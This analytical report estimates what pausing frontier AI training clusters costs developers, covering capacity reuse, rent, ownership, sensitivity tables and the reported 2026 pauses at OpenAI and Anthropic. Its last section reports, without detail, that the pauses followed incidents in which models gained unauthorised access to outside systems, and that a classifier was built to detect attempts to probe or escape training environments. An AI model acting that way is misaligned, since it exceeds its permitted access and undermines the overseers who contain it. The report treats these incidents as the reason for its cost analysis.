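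Two numbers determine u:

u = share of the capacity reused × value of the new work relative to the planned training

The cost formula sets the value of the planned training equal to the cost of the computing capacity it would have used, so other work worth 70% as much recovers 70% of the cost of the machines it runs on.

### Serving customers

Serving a finished model is the use most likely to fill a large cluster. Training hardware has plenty of memory, since serving needs only one or two bytes per parameter, plus working memory for each conversation. A model with two trillion parameters would take up 2 to 4 terabytes. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 13 terabytes, so each of the reference cluster's roughly 1,400 racks could hold its own copy. The copies work independently, so serving needs fast links only within a rack.

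Switching a cluster to other work takes little time compared with a pause of weeks. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, describe a system that lets reinforcement learning borrow accelerators normally used to serve customers. They found that loading a model and starting its software takes tens of seconds, which is too slow for a sudden burst of customer requests but hardly matters in a pause. *ModelLess* (2026) reports a delay of seconds for a system that reassigns whole groups of accelerators from one model to another. The system does not keep both models loaded because the second would take up memory that the first needs for long conversations.

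The model also has to be transferred to the cluster. Gao and colleagues note that training and serving clusters may sit in different data centres, with links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second between them. Transferring a 4-terabyte model would take about an hour at the lower speed and under three minutes at the higher. Testing the service and redirecting customers' requests would probably bring the total time for the switch to about a day.

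Software can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, and says in its share filing that the software that assigns work to them took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer without such software can use a paused cluster only for models it has already adapted to the cluster's chips. Location matters too. Anthropic says customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region. A research cluster may also need clearance before it can handle customers' data.

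Demand limits how much of the cluster could be used to serve users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $3.0 billion on serving paying and free users, or $16.7 million a day. The reference cluster would have expanded that by 43%. If the need for computing grew in step with revenue, it would have filled the extra capacity in about five weeks at the growth rate of that period, or about three months at the third quarter's slower rate. A two-week pause is shorter than either, so serving could have absorbed the whole cluster only if Anthropic was already turning away a lot of work.

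Demand also varies over the day. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Anthropic's subscribers used up their limits faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, because Anthropic had more capacity to spare at other hours. If extra machines help only in those six hours, they sit idle for three quarters of the day unless the developer uses them for research or for batch jobs, whose results customers don't need immediately.

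### Experiments, other training runs and safety tests

Small experiments suit a research cluster because they use the same chips and much of the same code as a large training run, and each needs fast links only among its own machines. If jobs are waiting, the scheduling software can start them within minutes. The limit is how many experiments researchers have ready. The reference cluster could run 200 experiments at once, each on 500 accelerators. If each lasted three days, researchers would have to design and analyze more than 900 experiments to fill a two-week pause.

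Of the alternatives, training another large model uses memory and networking most like the paused run does. It could start within hours or a day if its data and code are ready, but preparing them could take longer than the pause. A pretraining run that needs 40 days also won't fit into a 14-day pause, so the developer would have to interrupt it or delay the original run further.

RL on another model can expand or shrink to fit the spare machines. In Gao and colleagues' tests, generating attempts took over 70% of training time, and borrowing serving accelerators sped up training by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems that used a fixed number. The tests used models with only 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and borrowed at most 64 accelerators, so the gain on a frontier run could be quite different.

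A paused cluster may not be able to help with a training run at another site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its older Memphis data centre to its other sites. Those problems matter much less for serving a model to customers, because each copy of the model can stay on one kind of chip.

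Safety testing may be the most valuable use because it can shorten the pause, but it uses little of the cluster's capacity. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 four-hour attempts, and each accelerator can run ten at a time. The test needs 4,000 accelerator-hours, which is less than three minutes of the reference cluster's total capacity, though the attempts would still take four hours to finish. Training experimental models to study a fault would use far more. Tests in which a model runs code also need an isolated environment, which may take days or weeks to build.

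### Subletting to another firm

Renting the cluster to another company is too slow for most pauses. When SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the companies expected the machines to be available within a month. Under a second deal, which Google signed with SpaceX in June, Google pays a reduced rate while capacity builds up and the full rate only from October, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on Reuters.

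Both deals run into 2029, and neither filled a temporary gap. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk saying he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2".

A tenant also has to install its own software and later move out, and both firms need to be sure that neither can read the other's models or data. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency departure from SpaceX's clusters would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower service. That is an investment analyst's rough figure, but it suggests why a tenant would pay little for a large cluster it had to leave in two weeks. Even with the supplier's consent, subletting probably makes sense only for pauses of several months.

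### Why a ban on tool use leaves fewer options

A developer that pauses one training run can still put the cluster to most of these uses, but a ban on all tool use by its strongest models would rule out many of them. RL, safety tests and coding assistants depend on models that run code or use other software.

| Replacement work | One run stops | The strongest models may not use tools |
|---|---|---|
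| Serving customers | Possible | Older models, or the newest without tools |
| Small experiments | Possible | Possible with small models, but slower if researchers lose their coding assistants |
| Training other models | Possible | Pretraining, and RL on weaker models |
| Safety testing | Possible | Tests without tools |
| Subletting | Too slow for a pause of weeks | Too slow for a pause of weeks |

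A developer may allow exceptions as it secures each environment. OpenAI did this in August, moving safety and alignment work first. The speed of the security work then limits u. If the share of the cluster in use climbs steadily from zero to 80% over two weeks, it averages only 40% over that period.

New safeguards also reduce how much work each machine can do. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute a task needs, as OpenAI estimates, a fixed number of accelerators can do only about five sixths as much of the monitored work.

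### Evidence that developers were short of capacity

Anthropic has been short of computing capacity. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for eightyfold. Customers complained of outages and usage limits. When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers and removed the peak-hour restriction for two of its plans.

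Colossus 1 also shows that a cluster built for training can serve customers instead. As Tom's Hardware explained in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, its mix of chips was poorly suited to training Grok, but Anthropic could use it to serve Claude. The cluster had more than 220,000 accelerators, over twice as many as the reference cluster, though many were probably older and slower.

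There is less evidence about moving machines between uses within one company. *Aryl* (2022) offers a precedent, a system that lends idle machines that serve customers to training, but a pause would require lending training machines to customer service. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared computing, but Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 44% of its computing spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Anthropic was turning customers away while it spent most of its computing budget on research and internal use. Presumably it thought an extra hour of computing was worth at least as much for research as for serving customers, unless practical obstacles kept it from moving the machines.

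Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but that is an average over all its computing, so it doesn't show how much each additional chip moved from training to serving customers would earn. Doubling the usage limits for subscribers who pay a fixed monthly price brings in no extra revenue at first, although some may stay longer or recommend the product. Raising the limits for customers who pay by use can bring in money the same day.

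The shortage may also have eased. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* notes that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, and raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. Tom's Hardware reports that when demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys short-term computing, which typically costs more per unit. Anthropic evidently expects even the last machines it rents to be worth their price. These purchases are the best public clue to the value of extra capacity, but 100,000 more accelerators arriving at once would probably have been worth less apiece.

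### What replacement work is worth

The simplest way to value this work is by the market rent a developer avoids paying for other machines. At April's spot price of $4.08 per accelerator-hour, that would be $9.8 million a day if the work used the whole reference cluster, more than the $7.2 million a day the cluster costs.

The deals with SpaceX seem to imply even higher prices, though neither gives a reliable hourly rate. Google's $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs works out at $11.46 per GPU-hour, nearly four times the $3 assumed for the reference cluster. But that price includes other computing resources, and if the count refers to modules with two chips each, the rate would be $5.73 per chip. Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month comes to $7.78 per hour for each of the 220,000 accelerators in Colossus 1. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports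 that the deal also covered capacity at Colossus 2, so the true rate was lower.

Average revenue per accelerator-hour can greatly overstate what a paused cluster would earn. Anthropic earned $6.84 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. At a rent of $3 per accelerator-hour, that is $20.50 in revenue per accelerator-hour, or $49 million a day for the reference cluster. A paused cluster would probably earn less, because customers with the most valuable uses already have capacity. If the added hours earned a tenth of the average, they would bring in $2.05 each, about 68% of their rent, before any partner fees or marketing.

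A developer can instead estimate the value of freed machines by ranking its own projects by expected value per accelerator-hour. Suppose it works down the list until it runs out of machines. The first project left out is worth only slightly less than the last one included, so a few freed machines lose almost none of their value. Freeing 100,000 at once takes the developer further down the list, to less valuable projects. This is probably the best method for someone inside the company, provided that teams don't exaggerate the value of their own projects, but outsiders can't see the list.

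Any of these methods could give a u above 1. If u were really above 1, the developer should have moved the machines to other work before the pause, so such a result more likely means that the estimate is wrong or that something prevented the move.

Suppose the developer reuses 60% of the cluster for work worth 70% of what it had planned:

u = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The unrecovered rent falls from $7.2 million to $4.2 million a day, or from $101 million to $58 million over two weeks. If the developer pays for electricity separately, the cost of the extra power lowers u by about 0.015.

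The time it takes to switch matters more. If the machines stand idle for the first two days, u averages 0.36 over a two-week pause but only 0.14 over a three-day one.

The ranges below are judgements based on the conditions above, since no developer has published its own figures. They assume a pause of several weeks at a developer that is short of capacity.

| What stops | Capacity reused | Relative value of the work | u | Unrecovered rent per day |
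|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80–95% | 80–100% | 0.64–0.95 | $0.4–2.6 million |
| All tool use by the strongest models | 30–70% | 50–80% | 0.15–0.56 | $3.2–6.1 million |
| Every job on the cluster | None | | 0 | $7.2 million |

### Whether reuse only displaces later work

A sceptic might say that doing other work during the pause saves nothing. If the developer runs experiments it had planned for next month, it has only changed the order of its work, and the paused run still finishes two weeks late.

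A developer with a queue of projects can save money during a pause by changing their order. Suppose a run needs 90 days on the cluster, and a second project then needs the same machines for 14 days. Without a pause, the developer finishes both on day 104. If the run pauses for 14 days on day 30 and the second project uses the cluster in the meantime, both still finish by day 104. If the cluster stands idle during the pause, the developer doesn't finish both until day 118, and the extra 14 days cost $101 million in rent. Changing the order avoids losing machine time, though the delay to the first model may hurt the developer in other ways.

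The saving is smaller if the second project depends on the paused run. Experiments on the finished model can't start until that run is complete, and a project may turn out worse if researchers start it before they have learned from the run.

The objection is right about a developer with no work queued after the second project, because finishing that project early only frees machines that nobody needs. But such a developer also loses little by leaving the cluster idle, as long as its contract lasts beyond the delayed end of the work. If the contract would expire first, bringing the second project forward saves the developer from paying for 14 more days.

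The objection mostly doesn't apply to serving customers, because a person who reaches a usage limit today may do the work by hand or go to a competitor, and won't necessarily send the same request in two weeks. It applies more to batch jobs, which are closer to experiments because the customer has already agreed to wait.

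## The daily cost at 2025–2026 spending levels

A developer that rents the reference cluster and leaves all of it idle loses about $7.6 million a day, of which $7.2 million is rent and the rest is pay for idle staff. A developer that owns the cluster loses about $4.9 million a day. If other work recovers half the cost of the machines, the daily loss falls to $4.0 million for the renter and $2.6 million for the owner. These figures exclude the cost of stopping and restarting the training run.

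### From one cluster to a whole research fleet

These figures use a central value for each input. The renter pays $3 per accelerator-hour, including electricity. The owner makes equal payments over five years at 9%, and also pays for the buildings and the electricity an idle site uses. A team of 250 wastes a quarter of its time. Restarting after a pause of weeks costs a renter $10 million and an owner $7 million, because the owner's machine time is cheaper. Restarting after a one-day pause costs each a tenth as much.

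A site with one gigawatt of IT power would be slightly larger than Colossus 2. It would hold about 478,000 GB200s, or 4.8 reference clusters. Its costs would grow in proportion, except for staff costs, because the team would only double to 500 people.

Spending is a better guide than chip counts to the cost of a leading developer's whole research fleet. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is $137 million a day. If research takes half, as it did in 2025, it will cost $68 million a day. Anthropic's computing expense in the third quarter was $107 million a day. If at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, those uses cost at least $71 million a day. The table uses $70 million a day, enough to rent about 970,000 GB200s at $3 per accelerator-hour, and assumes 1,500 research staff.

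The Anthropic figure may be too high. The company spent $54 million a day on short-term computing in that quarter, and if all of it served customers, at most $53 million a day was left for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that research and internal use cost at least $33 million a day in the first half of the year. Daily spending was lower in 2025, at roughly $22 million for OpenAI's research and $11 million for Anthropic's model training.

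All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and three months means 90 days.

| | Reference cluster, owned | Reference cluster, rented | 1 GW site, owned | 1 GW site, rented | Research fleet, owned | Research fleet, rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking, per day | 3.5 | In rent | 16.9 | In rent | 34.2 | In rent |
| Buildings, per day | 0.85 | In rent | 4.1 | In rent | 8.3 | In rent |
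| Rent, per day | None | 7.2 | None | 34.5 | None | 70 |
| Electricity while idle, per day | 0.21 | In rent | 1.0 | In rent | 2.1 | In rent |
| Idle staff, per day | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Restart after one day | 0.7 | 1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Restart after a longer pause | 7 | 10 | 33 | 48 | 68 | 97 |
| **One day**, u = 0 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 26 | 40 | 53 | 82 |
| u = 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 47 |
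| u = 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 13 | 19 |
| **Two weeks**, u = 0 | 76 | 116 | 350 | 540 | 721 | 1,110 |
| u = 0.5 | 44 | 65 | 196 | 299 | 409 | 616 |
| u = 0.9 | 18 | 25 | 74 | 106 | 160 | 224 |
| **Three months**, u = 0 | 451 | 690 | 2,070 | 3,210 | 4,270 | 6,590 |
| u = 0.5 | 245 | 366 | 1,080 | 1,660 | 2,260 | 3,440 |
| u = 0.9 | 80 | 106 | 293 | 421 | 658 | 916 |

Some of these combinations are unlikely. Switching a cluster to serving customers takes about a day, so a one-day pause could reach a u of 0.9 only if enough experiments were already waiting to run. A u of 0.9 is also unlikely for a whole research fleet. Research took about two thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so the company would have had to triple the capacity serving users to keep those machines busy. For a halt that large, the rows for 0 and 0.5 are more realistic.

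The owned research fleet is hypothetical because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines. It gives a rough idea of what a similar halt would cost a company like Google.

### Checking the totals against other figures

No research institute appears to have published an estimate of what a training pause costs. The closest is Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, which models an American hyperscaler's one-gigawatt site filled with GB200s. It puts the cost at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $23.3 million a day for the site. The owned site in the table would cost $22.8 million a day, including electricity at full use.

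The two results agree partly because they share inputs. The reference cluster's hardware price also comes from Epoch AI, and the model's annual cost for servers is 24% of their price, close to the 26% for a five-year payment at 9%. The model includes maintenance, site staff, taxes and water, which the table leaves out, but these evidently don't change the total much.

If the servers lasted only three years, the model's total would rise to about $13 billion a year, or $36 million a day. A gigawatt rents for $34.5 million a day at $3 per accelerator-hour, so a cloud company charging that rate could still nearly cover its costs.

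Anthropic's actual spending on computing, $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, is a more independent check. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, estimates that the company had about 2 GW at the start of the year, and OpenAI's memo put it at about 1.4 GW. Dividing the spending by these capacities gives $25 million and $35 million per gigawatt per day. Both figures are probably too high because the fleet grew during those six months. The rent in the table may therefore be somewhat high for an average machine in Anthropic's fleet, which includes older chips and cheaper ones from Amazon and Google.

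### Dean Lee's estimate

The commentator Dean Lee published a much lower figure in a September 2026 essay. He assumed that a chip costs $35,000 and lasts 36 to 48 months, and estimated that leaving 50,000 chips idle costs $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day. His arithmetic is sound, since his inputs give $24 to $32 per chip per day, or $1.2 million to $1.6 million for all 50,000, but he left out interest, networking and buildings.

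| Cost per chip per day | |
|---|---|
| Lee's price and lifetimes | $24–32 |
| The same with interest at 9% | $30–38 |
| $50,000 for the chip, server and networking, over five years at 9% | $35 |
| Adding buildings | $44 |
| Adding electricity while idle | $46 |
| Renting at $3 an hour | $72 |

Leaving 50,000 chips idle would cost an owner $2.3 million a day and a renter $3.6 million, not counting staff and restart costs. Lee assumes the chips last longer, which brings his figure down to about half the owner's cost and a third of the renter's.

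His chip price looks low for current hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein of $3.4 million for the computing hardware in a rack of 72 GB200s, or $47,000 per chip. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. That is $96,000 to $150,000 per chip, though a developer ordering tens of thousands would pay much less per chip.

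Lee also assumed that nobody reuses the machines, which raises his estimate. The loss would be $24 to $32 per chip if other work recovered 30% to 48% of an owner's cost, or 56% to 67% of a renter's. Those recovery rates are plausible when a developer stops a whole class of work, so his total could be about right for a pause of that kind.

### Which inputs change the result most

The table below shows how changing one input at a time affects the cost of a two-week pause on the reference cluster, with u at 0.5. Before any change, the pause costs $65 million for a rented cluster and $44 million for an owned one.

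| Input | Range | Cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators idled (rented) | 50,000 to 440,000 | $35–271 million |
| Recovered share u (rented) | 0.95 to 0 | $20–116 million |
| Market price per accelerator-hour (rented) | $1.80 to $7.19 | $45–136 million |
| Contract price per accelerator-hour (rented) | $2.50 to $4 | $57–82 million |
| Idle staff (rented) | $50,000 to $1.4 million a day | $61–80 million |
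| Restart (rented) | $1 million to $22 million | $56–77 million |
| Purchase price of the site (owned) | $35 billion to $60 billion per GW | $43–65 million |
| Useful life of servers (owned) | 6 years to 3 | $41–57 million |
| Cost of capital (owned) | 5% to 18% | $40–53 million |

The size of the halt affects the total most, ranging from half the reference cluster to a run that fills Colossus 2. The recovered share comes next, with a nearly sixfold range. Staff pay, useful life and the cost of capital each change the total by 40% or less in most of the range, although useful life gets far more attention from investors.

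The purchase price is given as a range because estimates differ. Bernstein puts it at $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia has said $50–60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is probably looking ahead to more expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used $44 billion, and Epoch's later methodology uses $38 billion.

The range for the cost of capital widened in the autumn of 2026. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) gives a yield of 4.93% on ten-year American government bonds and about 18% on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reports, in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), that the extra yield investors demand on CoreWeave's debt rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months. Part of the 18% yield covers the chance that CoreWeave won't repay, so the return investors expect is lower. Lenders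 would presumably also accept a lower yield on a planned $4.5 billion loan that Waters describes, because it is backed by CoreWeave's chips and a contract with Meta.

Rental prices also changed quickly. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes a rise of 20% to 70% over a year, but by late November 2026 prices were falling. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information, cites an executive at one AI service provider who said multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. It also reports that the head of another company had negotiated three-to-five-year leases at up to 20% below the October average. A 40% drop would cut a $3 rent to $1.80.

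Short-term prices remained much higher. Freedom Bunker cites a price tracker that listed the B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October. The B300 is faster than the GB200, so $7.19 is a generous upper limit for the reference cluster.

### Unknown facts and choices of method

A developer could settle much of this uncertainty from its own records. It knows how many accelerators a run uses, what it pays for them, how many it moved to other work during a pause and how long the restart took. If OpenAI or Anthropic published these numbers for one pause, the ranges for size, contract price and restart would nearly disappear.

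But even the developer's own accountants would have to choose a price for an idle hour. Suppose the records show 100,000 accelerators, a rental price of $3 and a u of 0.5, all exact. The same pause would cost $65 million at the contract price and between $45 million and $136 million at the market prices in the table.

The market price better suits a developer that is buying extra capacity at the time, as Anthropic was in the third quarter. The contract price better suits a developer with spare machines, provided it will need the extra days to finish its work.

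Useful life is a forecast that the developer can't set arbitrarily or verify from its own records until the chips are old.

### Compared with revenue and cash

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. That is $137 million a day, the same as OpenAI's computing budget. News reports in late September 2026 had put the rate near $70 billion, or $192 million a day. That was too high because it included about $20 billion that belonged to OpenAI's partners, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

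| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million a day | $183 million a day |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $118 million a day | $6 million a day |
| Cash flow | −$123 million a day (forecast for 2026) | +$22 million a day (first half of 2026) |
| Cash in hand | Not public | $131 billion before its share sale |

OpenAI's revenue and loss figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) puts the loss, including pay in shares, at about $13.5 billion for the quarter, or $147 million a day. The cash flow figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Anthropic's cash figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,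 by the newsletter writer Zvi, and Dina reports that the November share sale raised more than $100 billion in addition.

An idle reference cluster costs a renter about 4% of Anthropic's daily revenue each day, or 6% of OpenAI's daily revenue, calculated from its annual rate. An idle research fleet would cost $72 million a day, or 39% of Anthropic's daily revenue and 53% of OpenAI's.

A pause that costs a small share of a company's revenue can still use much of its cash flow, because most revenue goes to other expenses. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), and it also had to pay staff and sales partners. About 24 cents of each dollar of revenue remained as cash flow. A two-week pause that cost $65 million would have equalled 5% of two weeks' revenue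 but 22% of two weeks' cash flow. At a company with the same revenue that kept only 5 cents per dollar, the pause would have used all of the two weeks' cash flow.

OpenAI has no free cash flow, so it must raise money for any extra spending from investors or lenders. The $65 million equals about 13 hours of its cash burn. Idling the whole research fleet for three months would cost $6.6 billion, or 60% of the $11 billion that Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* says the company raised in November. The same $6.6 billion is 5% of the cash Anthropic held before its share sale.

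A pause would put less immediate strain on a developer's cash than these totals suggest, because it would add few extra payments while it lasted. OpenAI's $45 billion forecast already includes the rent on its research machines. The extra payments come later, when the developer rents more time to finish the delayed work.

Világgazdaság argues that slower development could improve Anthropic's efficiency, because only 27% of its computing spending serves paying customers. That could happen if the company used research machines to serve waiting customers, or ordered fewer machines in future. Otherwise, slower research would leave most of the bills unchanged, and the company would get less for its money.

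Those bills will grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, or $282 million a day. If two thirds of that went to research, an idle research fleet would cost about $190 million a day in rent, nearly three times the figure in the table.

### How the cost grows with time

Restart costs make up most of the cost of a very short pause. Halting the rented reference cluster for an hour costs $300,000 in rent if nothing else runs, while stopping and restarting costs $300,000 to $1.1 million. Ten one-hour halts could therefore cost a developer more than one ten-hour halt.

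Accumulated daily charges exceed a $10 million restart cost after 1.3 days if the cluster stays idle, 2.5 days with u at 0.5 and about nine days with u at 0.9. Reuse raises the restart's share of the total cost because it lowers only the machine costs. With u at 0.9, the restart is 40% of the total for a two-week pause and 9% for a three-month pause.

The cost per day also tends to fall as the developer finds other work for the cluster. Suppose that in a two-week pause, the rented cluster is idle for two days and then runs at a u of 0.9 for the other twelve. The first two days cost $15.1 million and the next twelve cost $12.8 million. Including the cost of the restart, the total is $38 million, about 50% more than if the other work had started immediately. Preparing replacement jobs before a pause could therefore save more than negotiating a slightly lower rent.

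Over three months, new deliveries can push the daily cost back up. Anthropic's computing expense more than doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, from $49 million to $107 million a day. The three-month totals in the table assume a fixed fleet, so they may be too low for a halt that also idles new research machines.

A pause of many months gives the developer time to change its contracts. If the reference cluster had a 90-day notice clause like the one in Anthropic's SpaceX contract, and the developer gave notice on the first day, it would pay $648 million in rent and nothing after that. Keeping the cluster idle for six months would cost $1.3 billion. But if the developer gave notice and was ready to resume on day 100, it would have no machines, so giving notice makes sense only if it expects a much longer pause or can easily rent elsewhere.

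Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun returning chips to SpaceX and that SpaceX has cut its rents. Customers evidently give up machines when conditions change, but nothing public connects this case with a training pause.

Subletting also becomes practical over many months. A developer that pays $3 an hour and finds a tenant at $1.80 recovers 60% of its rent. Finding a tenant for 100,000 accelerators would have been difficult in late November. NOWnews reports that at one event for trading computing contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Owners trying to sell their hardware also had many competitors. According to a Goldman Sachs note relayed by Freedom Bunker, an unusually large number of used B300s had come onto the market after new American export rules.

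In a very long pause, the developer may save the most on machines it has ordered but not yet received. 22V Research expects Anthropic's capacity to grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, so suppliers have yet to build most of it. A delay costs a supplier much less if it has not yet bought the chips than if it has already installed them. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon don't let it insist on a delay, but a supplier with other customers waiting might accept one. If demand for chips were falling, the supplier would have more reason to hold Anthropic to the original dates.

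## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and how developers had planned for one

None of the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 seems to have been long enough for the company to sublet its machines or return them. The shortest with known dates lasted 11 days, and the longest is due to last at least six weeks. Most followed incidents in which the companies' models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during training or testing.

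### OpenAI's holds in July and August

OpenAI's first hold, after the July incident, covered research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote in its August account that it restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly". Some jobs then resumed, while others needed changes first.

A second hold began in early August on Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and many of those jobs were still waiting on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models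 over cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed the two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment, but gave no start or end date. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold that day. The company started the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The hold therefore lasted at least 10 days, or 39 if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the July incident to its own models.

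OpenAI kept at least some of its research machines running during the pause. It ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked, and it moved safety and alignment jobs to the secured environments first. Fortune reported that work on customer products also continued.

### OpenAI's halt in September

Another incident on 20 September led OpenAI to announce a much broader halt, covering all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of those models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

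Some copies of a wire report, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September, perhaps because someone dropped the zero from "20". That date would make the pause 29 days long and multiply the estimated rent by 2.6.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences on a large scale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and that OpenAI fixed them. The testing and repairs probably determined how long the pause lasted, but they may have used little of the idle capacity. Testing that took 400,000 accelerator-hours, a hundred times as many as the safety test priced earlier, would occupy the whole reference cluster for only four hours.

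Because the halt also covered internal inference, researchers probably lost their best coding assistants. The estimate for a whole research fleet assumes that 1,500 staff waste a quarter of their time. If losing them raised that share to half, 11 days would cost another $23 million in pay.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused RL on unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer. It used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. Anthropic wrote that most RL had resumed by 31 August, but that some environments were still paused, pending either a manual review or a better version of the classifier. The company had also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

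A developer that removes some environments from a training run can continue the run on the rest, although the model may then learn less of what the developer wanted to teach it. Anthropic's month-long freeze in April was even milder, because it stopped changes to environments but not training.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, the most recent pause announced by early December (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Smaller research projects have continued and will make up for only part of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

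Delaying a run that has not started idles only the capacity reserved for it, and Anthropic had time to find other uses for that capacity. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share filing of 26 October disclosed a decision to delay a new base model by more than a month. Anthropic therefore knew about the gap before November began, five weeks before Amodei's essay made headlines. The blog notes that outsiders cannot verify the original start date or see when pretraining begins, but it argues that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

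Some of the reserved machines may also have been unavailable for other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the six weeks to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. If the company took accelerators offline to do that, their rent is partly a cost of better security, which it might have had to pay even if it had not delayed the release.

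Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones. This restricts the use of a finished model and leaves the accelerators free for other work, so its main drawback is slower research.

### What the pauses may have cost

The table applies the daily estimates to the length of each pause, as if each had affected one rented reference cluster. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The last three columns use different values of the recovered share u. The table counts "several weeks" as three to four.

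| Pause | Days | u = 0.9 | u = 0.5 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL on its latest models | 14 | 25 | 65 | 116 |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | 10–39 | 11–42 | 40–154 | 76–294 |
| OpenAI, halt after 20 September | 11 | 22 | 53 | 93 |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | 21–28 | 32–40 | 93–121 | 169–221 |
| Anthropic, delay to pretraining | 42 or more | 45 | 166 | 317 |

The rows for the largest planned RL run and the pretraining delay leave out the $10 million restart cost because those runs had apparently not started. The rows should not be added together, because OpenAI's two August pauses probably overlapped and the same machines may have been idle for both.

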